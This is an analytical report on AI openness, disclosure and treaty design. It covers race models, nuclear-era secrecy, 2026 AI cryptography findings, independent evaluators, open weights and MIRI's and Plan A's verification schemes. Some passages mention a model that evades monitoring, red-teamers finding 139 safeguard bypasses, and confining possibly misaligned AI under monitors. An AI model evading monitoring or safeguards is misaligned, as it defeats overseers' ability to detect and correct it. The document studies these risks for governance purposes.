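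His main worry is that openness makes the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so leads shrink. Suppose an essential safeguard takes six months to build, and developers can't start on it until the AI system is almost finished. A leader that is three months ahead must either skip the safeguard or let a less careful rival overtake it. A leader faces the same choice if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

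By ChinaTalk's estimates, a safeguard that takes six months would use up almost all of America's present lead over China, but less than half of the lead the country would have if Chinese developers could not learn from American work.

Openness also adds competitors, any of which might be reckless. If each developer near the frontier had a 10% chance of going ahead without the safeguard, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

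On the other hand, openness lets outsiders notice what insiders miss. Bostrom thinks developers deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get much quicker feedback on what it can do. Outside researchers may also care more about the public than about the company's success. And if many people have advanced AI, a small group is less likely to monopolise its benefits. But this protection is unreliable, because when algorithms are free, whoever owns the most computing power has the advantage. AI systems that share the same published code may also share the same flaw.

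Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. He favours openness about developers' goals and how they govern themselves, and about safety techniques as long as it does not reveal too much else. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may speed up the race. Publishing methods and code does less harm while dangerous AI is far off, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A developer could start open and close later, but rivals have little reason to trust a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment.

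The AI Futures Project can recommend publishing nearly all algorithms under Plan A because the plan's treaty is supposed to give developers the time for safety work that they would otherwise get only from a lead over their rivals. Without a treaty, the same openness could leave nobody with that time.

### A race in which care costs speed

Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman formalized the worry about close races in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and m, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. The losers' caution does not affect the risk, because nobody builds their systems.

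A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The enmity between teams, e, is 0 if they do not mind who wins and 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team raises its safety by a small amount d, it gains d in the 1/n of cases in which it wins. But it also lowers its chance of winning by about d/m, and each win it gives up costs it e × s. The gain and the loss balance when

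s = m / (ne),

up to the maximum of 1. With m at 2 and e at 1, two teams would each choose complete safety. Four teams would choose 0.5, so there would be a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the four teams' enmity fell to 0.5, they would be completely safe again. A higher m also helps, because winning then depends more on skill and less on taking risks.

Knowledge changes the result. The table shows two teams with m at 2 and e at 1.

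| What each team knows | Winner's average safety | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 100% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 58% | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it can win only by taking more risk. Since it gains nothing from a rival's success, it abandons safety altogether. The stronger team has to allow for this, so its lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of 0.1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and it needs a lead of at least 1 to be completely safe.

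Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. But their formulas can rank the risks differently when enmity is lower. With m at 1 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and it can fall to 42% if both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, a team that is clearly behind may prefer losing to a careful rival over winning with an unsafe AI.

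Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They let the team with the lower score win sometimes, and varied how decisive a small lead is. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead was more decisive. They also found that revealing capabilities lowers the risk if the teams discover that they are far apart, but raises it if they discover that they are close. Tan similarly found that monitoring can either calm a rival or make it rush.

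These results give closely matched companies a reason not to announce every internal advance. They are a weak reason to keep governments uninformed, because the models don't include a government that could use the information to slow everyone down. Rivals can also test one another's released AI systems, so secrecy mainly hides the unreleased ones, which may be the most dangerous.

### Nuclear secrecy and Bohr's open world

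The United States tried broad secrecy with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about producing them secret unless officials chose to release it. Passing it on could carry the death penalty in the most serious cases. The law also stopped the government from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although the CIA had thought 1953 more likely. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet agents details of the design before the secrecy law existed. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Secrecy may have done more to slow countries without spies at Los Alamos, but they also lacked enriched uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to make. Someone who steals an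 AI model's weights has no comparable material to make and needs only computers to run the model.

Officials also used secrecy to conceal harm. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff were told to withhold documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, even though they would not have helped anyone build a bomb. Most Americans didn't learn how extensive the experiments were until the 1990s.

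The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the bomb project, foresaw that secrecy would make the Soviet Union suspicious. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, without giving away technical details. He hoped this would build enough trust for the countries to agree on controls. Churchill was hostile, and that September the two leaders decided to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched. In a public letter to the United Nations in June 1950, Bohr went further and called for an "open world", in which people and information could move freely across borders. He thought countries could not trust one another without knowing what the others were doing.

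Bohr's earlier proposal, to tell Stalin about the bomb project, was more practical than his later call for an open world. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him officially would have given away little, though nobody knows whether he would have responded. An open world required a dictatorship to give up the secrecy it depended on. Governments could apply the earlier proposal to AI by telling each other which dangerous abilities their models have, without explaining how to reproduce them.

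### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Several AI discoveries in 2026 raised the question of how much to reveal about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, meaning one meant to withstand future quantum computers. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to crack. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. Publishing the attack was almost entirely beneficial, because no real systems relied on HAWK yet.

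The next disclosure was less orderly. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a new method of attacking lattice problems, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours then spread that encryption was about to fail. Anthropic published the work on November 30. The method needs a quantum computer and beats older attacks only on keys much longer than anyone uses. A critic quoted in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi) blamed the weeks of secrecy for an unnecessary panic. Anthropic needed time to establish that the result was harmless, but a short early statement that no current system was at risk might have prevented much of the alarm.

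A separate discovery was more serious. On December 2, American security agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. In their joint statement, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* dates to December 5, they said the threat to the public was not immediate. They had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

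Computer security researchers ordinarily tell a program's developer about a flaw and publish it after the developer has repaired it. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre says to hold a finding back for longer when it is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. A new attack on common cryptography fits that description, and it is also slow to repair because nobody can patch the mathematics and every affected organisation has to switch to a different method. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

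Keeping the method secret does not stop people from protecting themselves, as long as they know which systems to replace. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of cryptography. But the warning also reveals that a weakness exists, and a rival can then direct its own models to look for it. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly showed every government that a nuclear weapon would work.

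HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also asked the companies to leave such research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

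That comparison points to a problem with the strict world. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Here it told everyone to stop using the weak systems, which would be a poor way to preserve them for spying. But the public still cannot judge whether the request was reasonable, because the evidence is secret. A law could at least require the agency to justify such a request to a court or to Congress.

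Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause would leave defenders ignorant while adversaries kept looking. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on trusting her motives. The companies, which cited her in their statement, also have an interest in continuing their research.

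The evidence partly supports her. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, others probably can too. If Chinese developers stay about seven months behind, they could repeat the work around mid-2027. OpenAI and Anthropic should have protected themselves by then, but many banks, hospitals and governments will probably take longer. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn of a weakness. Secrecy therefore helps only if people use the limited time it gives them to replace their systems.

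But the NSA's reported request was narrower than a ban on research. Limiting the work to a small team would reduce the risk of leaks, and the team could still warn defenders. However, it might not include the outside cryptographers best able to check the work. After Anthropic's November papers, a group of more than 20 cryptographers asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. This would help defenders choose replacements while telling attackers little except which systems to avoid.

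### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Secrecy about safety is harder to justify. If only the company knows that its model evades monitoring, regulators cannot intervene, customers cannot avoid the model and other developers cannot check their own. The company may also fail to recognise the danger, for the reason Bostrom gives.

Governments can hide such findings too. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US government exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The government never published the resulting report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. It could have withheld the working attacks and still told people which kinds of safeguards had failed.

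Outside evaluators offer a compromise between secrecy and publication because they examine confidential material and tell the public their conclusions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers with early access to an OpenAI product found security faults that the company's own tests had missed. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Neither company gave the other its model weights.

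Independent evaluators gained much deeper access in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors working inside the company, each within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

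METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without the review, outsiders would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. They now know METR's conclusion but cannot check the examples behind it. Anthropic also redacted METR's study of the company's acceleration, so readers of that study are in the same position.

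The company decides what is confidential, and even when it has a good reason for a redaction, it also benefits if the report looks reassuring. A fairer arrangement would let evaluators show the full evidence to a government body that does not compete with the company, and say publicly how much they left out of the report.

Outsiders face a similar difficulty when a company limits access to a model because of its abilities. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) calls Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview responsible, but objects that the public saw mostly the model's successes. Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous leading model. Anthropic could have published how often Mythos raised false alarms without helping anyone carry out an attack. It did not, so outsiders could not tell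 how useful the model would be to an attacker or a defender.

Incidents are usually the easiest thing to disclose, once the people affected have fixed the vulnerability. A month after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, it published a report acknowledging that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other companies can use that finding to improve their own response.

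### Open weights and misuse

The case for secrecy is strongest for the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, because a company can control who uses those abilities only while it keeps the weights private. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but decided to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

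A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patients' records to an AI company, a university can examine its internal workings, and users can keep it even if its developer wants to withdraw it. These benefits are a reason to look for ways to publish models that lack the most dangerous skills.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. General improvement between the two models had therefore added about 57 percentage points, while the filtering removed fewer than ten. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4.

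Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it depends on the same skills as ordinary programming, and a model that can repair a program can often find a way to break it. Biology may be easier, since some of the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small open models. The models still lacked this knowledge after substantial retraining on such text, and the filtering had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right papers might get round the filter.

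*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes a consensus in computer security that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it, and that outside scrutiny usually makes it safer. This principle applies well to AI safeguards, which should still work when attackers know how they are built. It applies less well to model weights, because publishing them gives everyone a model that can carry out attacks.

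Delaying the release of a model's weights can preserve some of the benefits of openness. A developer could give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos, then publish the weights once the model's attacks no longer work on most important systems. This would be suitable for models with hacking skills, provided small organisations install the fixes, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen that has no vaccine or treatment.

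## Could a treaty restricting AI research hold?

A government can order its own companies to secure their models' weights, but it needs a treaty with a foreign government to stop that country's companies from training similar models. The treaty must define the forbidden activity precisely enough for both sides to recognise a breach. Each side must be able to detect the other's breaches and respond before they bring a decisive advantage, and both must know what would end the limits. The joint steps the United States and China took in 2026 set no limits on AI, so there is no compliance to verify yet. MIRI, an American nonprofit, has proposed a halt that could last for decades, while the AI Futures Project, another American nonprofit, has proposed a slower, supervised approach to superintelligence.

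### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would limit the number of operations used to train a model, because operations are easier to check than the model's abilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute, and that only a few companies have enough of it to build frontier models.

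| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing; developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train the most advanced models of 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and by the middle of that year developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from changing them much.

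The draft also controls chips, which it counts in units of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored building. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s can perform about 10^22 operations in a week, so a banned run of 10^24 would take them about two years.

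MIRI would also ban research that advances general AI or makes breaches harder to detect, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The United States and China would govern the treaty through a council in which each had a veto. Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means.

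Scher and colleagues think the halt has to be global. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The limits would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting them include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence.

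### Plan A's rising limit

Under Plan A, the two governments would let AI become more capable, but at a pace they agreed on. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that each country would first declare its computing infrastructure, then everyone would pause new training runs, and training would resume after long negotiations.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, describes the remaining steps. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They trace existing chips through sales records, expecting to find about 98.5% of them, and move the ones they find to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's machines.

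From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raised at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and set it to work on alignment. These systems might be misaligned, so the plan relies on confinement. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Superintelligence would follow around 2040, or later if alignment was still unsolved.

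Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the probability of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse.

The AI Futures Project's plan is vague about which research to ban. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that countries would see one another's AI research, object to whatever worried them and perhaps agree to forbid it. A critic of the plan imagines American regulators wanting to ban models that keep learning while customers use them. Chinese regulators see no problem with these models, and the two presidents end up bargaining and threatening each other. The AI Futures Project replied that countries would have to muddle through case by case, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. MIRI's list of permitted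 techniques avoids some of these disputes, but only by forbidding new methods until someone approves them.

### How inspectors would check

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) thinks some AI agreements are workable but expects detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles. A government might let inspectors into a data centre but still refuse to show them the software in its drones. Both proposals concentrate on data centres, where several verification methods could support one another.

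| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, compared with factory and sales records | Missing chips | Chips that someone diverted before the register began |
| Visits to data centres | Undeclared chips and tampering with monitors | What the chips are computing, and sites nobody declared |
| Records of data traffic | Training disguised as ordinary use | Work on chips outside the monitored sites |
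| Satellite images and electricity use | Large hidden data centres | Small sites, or chips inside another industrial plant |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Banned research, including work that needs few chips | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

The hardest technical job for inspectors is telling training apart from ordinary use. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore limit how much data each rack of chips sends. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. But researchers have developed training methods that exchange compressed updates less often, so this limit would slow training but not prevent it.

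*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding devices that record the traffic, and isolated computers that repeat a random sample of the work to check that the results match. If inspectors repeated one computation in 1,000, a cheat would have a 63% chance of being caught after falsifying 1,000 computations and a 99% chance after falsifying 5,000. Hiding a large training run would require falsifying far more. However, the computers that repeat the work could leak customers' data or a company's methods to the inspecting country.

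Kokotajlo's group estimates that the equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to prepare. Friedman is more sceptical. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Governments would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes. If they wanted a treaty soon after a disaster, they would have to begin with human inspectors and incomplete tools.

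### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Even with perfect inspection, a compute limit would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate of about three times a year. The table shows how much more effective a training run of fixed size would become.

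| Years after the limit starts | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |

At the faster rate, after three years a permitted run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as a run of about 2 × 10^26 operations at the original efficiency. The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. To keep the same control over what people could build in private, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100s to less than one within about a year and a half, or two and a half years at the slower rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* also estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

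A treaty would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat even if it did not ban research, because companies would have less compute for experiments. But a single discovery can matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The potential for such discoveries is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

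A compute threshold can quickly become outdated. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A rule covering only models above that threshold, like the publication bans in CFG's scenario, would have missed most of them. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, but at sixfold annual progress it would allow the equivalent of a 10^26-operation run after about two and a half years.

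Kaplan was replying to a proposal for a different measure, which Zvi describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies compare and limit their models by how well they predict text after the first stage of training. This would account for better algorithms, but not for the later training that teaches a model to solve problems. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same prediction error, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower error, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on prediction error would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

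Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models with resident auditors and checks on how much AI is speeding up research. These would give a better picture of danger than counting the computing operations used in training. But they come after training, while MIRI wants to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. A treaty could use both approaches by setting a compute limit and having inspectors lower it whenever tests of permitted models show unexpected progress.

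### The Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

The first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control failed over enforcement and the timing of disarmament. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that a United Nations authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Under his plan, no country could veto its own punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

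The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, and it had little reason to trust an organisation where America's allies held a majority. The United States tested two more bombs that July, while the talks continued. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

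Both AI proposals try to avoid this outcome by having the United States and China accept limits and inspections together. China would also gain from Plan A, because it is behind and would end up close to a tie. That makes the deal harder to win support for in Washington. MIRI's treaty lets both countries keep a veto, which makes it easier to join, but the council could then do little about a breach by either. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence and means of retaliation.

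The Biological Weapons Convention had the opposite problem. Countries joined but did not have to prove they were complying. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but gave no one the right to inspect a laboratory. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

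In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Biological Weapons Convention's formal route for complaints led to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much stronger evidence of a weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

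AI chips are easier to monitor than biological laboratories. Many companies sell fermenters, which can make either vaccines or weapons, whereas advanced chips come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Research on algorithms is much closer to biology in how hard it is to monitor. Scher and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblowers to help because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was at least that large, and it stayed secret for well over a decade. Whistleblowers are therefore useful alongside chip controls but a poor substitute for them.

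### When disasters have led to agreements

A disaster could create the political will that both proposals lack. An analysis in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, found that past warning shots tended to lead to international agreements when five conditions were already in place: a trusted institution existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests were aligned, and somebody had a solution ready.

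Chernobyl met all five conditions. Its fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany and plainly came from the Soviet Union, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted. Countries adopted two binding conventions within five months. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. Fukushima had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

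The ozone treaty shows how long preparation can take. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. After the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, governments took only two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, because the UN had already built a framework for talks and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. By contrast, countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement after Covid-19. Their agreement has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States.

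These are only a few well-known cases, and The Option Space calls its findings a rough map, not a predictive model. The agreements also differ in what they require. The Chernobyl conventions require countries to report accidents and help one another, which is much easier than giving up a technology. The Montreal Protocol ended the use of valuable products, but only when substitutes were available. No company has a substitute for superintelligence that would earn as much.

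AI currently lacks most of the five conditions. No international body has the atomic agency's combination of expertise and trust, and investigators might argue for months about what caused an AI disaster. After a disaster, a treaty on reporting incidents therefore seems much more likely than a ban on research. MIRI suggests reaching its full agreement in stages, starting with transparency, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with American rules that could later become international ones.

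### Could a secret project win?

A treaty would be worse than useless if it stopped careful developers while a secret project built superintelligence. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% range) if it prepared well for a year before the deal. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that the secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

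That figure depends heavily on algorithms. If they kept improving sixfold a year and the secret project could copy them, it would make up for having a thirtieth of the compute in about two years, and would then be where the laboratories were before the deal. Plan A makes copying easier by publishing research. To compensate, it would ban many algorithmic improvements and make legal models more capable mainly by adding chips, which a secret project cannot copy. MIRI would restrict the research, which gives a secret project less to copy but requires closer supervision of researchers.

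### What if the treaty collapses?

Adding chips makes the treaty's collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway loop of AI improving AI about five times as fast, so the loop would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year without the treaty would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

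Plan A aims to deter cheating by putting each country's data centres where its rival could destroy them. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending coded permission. Forethought doubts that anyone could detect cheating and act on it within days, and doubts even more that a government would choose to. Retaliation would leave both countries without their data centres. To prevent a quick rebuild, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because it would go from having about half as many chips as America to having a tenth as many.

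Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. However, better software leaks to secret projects and may produce models whose reasoning people cannot read, while larger models can reason in plain text. MIRI's draft avoids part of the jump by restricting research, but it lets chip factories keep running, so some of the danger would remain.

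Whether a treaty that might collapse is worth having depends on the danger without one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the treaty lasts and 60% if it collapses, and that it has a 40% chance of collapsing. The total risk is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60%, or 27%. The treaty is safer only if the risk without one is higher than that, so people who think that risk is 50% should want the treaty and people who think it is 10% should not.

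### Stagnation and intrusive powers

Some people instead fear a treaty that never ends. This could happen under MIRI's draft, because a consensus on alignment might never form and either the United States or China could veto a higher limit. MIRI replies that governments can shorten a long halt if they solve the problems early, and that people could still use existing AI and build specialised tools. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's abilities would change society as much as the internet did over 20 years.

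Past nuclear agreements suggest that an AI treaty would be more likely to collapse than to last permanently. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years. The American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. If an AI treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two, although it would let the pause continue if alignment remained unsolved.

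A government could use the powers needed to enforce a treaty, such as tracking chips and questioning researchers, against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. These safeguards would help in a democracy with independent courts, but would offer little protection to a researcher in China.

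The rules need not intrude on most people at first, because hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that nobody would lose a laptop or phone under Plan A. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, as it would in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments might limit it or require chips that cannot train AI. But if algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would rather supervise a few thousand researchers now.

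## How do lives lost to delay weigh against catastrophe?

A treaty that worked would also delay any cures that only more advanced AI could find, and people would die waiting for them. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this point in *The costs of caution* (2023), written amid calls for a moratorium on AI development. About 150,000 people die every day, and she argues that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. AI might replace today's tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers with the equivalent of hundreds of millions of better ones. A cure for cancer that would otherwise have come in 2200 could then arrive within years. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still wanted development to slow down because humanity could not recover from the worst outcome.

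### The break-even point

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. A year's delay would cost 60 million lives. If the delay lowered the probability of extinction by d, it would also save an expected 8.2 billion × d lives. The two are equal when

d = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%.

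Delay therefore saves lives on average if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point is about 0.07 points.

These figures fall if other research would have found the same cures anyway. They also fall if the risk of catastrophe is high, because some of the people who die waiting would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. If the risk is still 50% after the delay, the first break-even point drops from 0.73 to 0.37 percentage points. Slow clinical trials alone do not lower the figures. If every cure takes eight years to reach patients, a year's delay still makes every cure a year late, and the extra deaths come eight years later.

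Counting years of life instead of deaths changes the result again, because people who die in a given year are older than average. If saving them would give them 15 more years each, and extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone, the break-even point falls to 0.27 points. But if AI could make old people young again and let everyone live for centuries, a person who died waiting would lose as much as a person who died in the catastrophe, and the figure would return to about 0.73.

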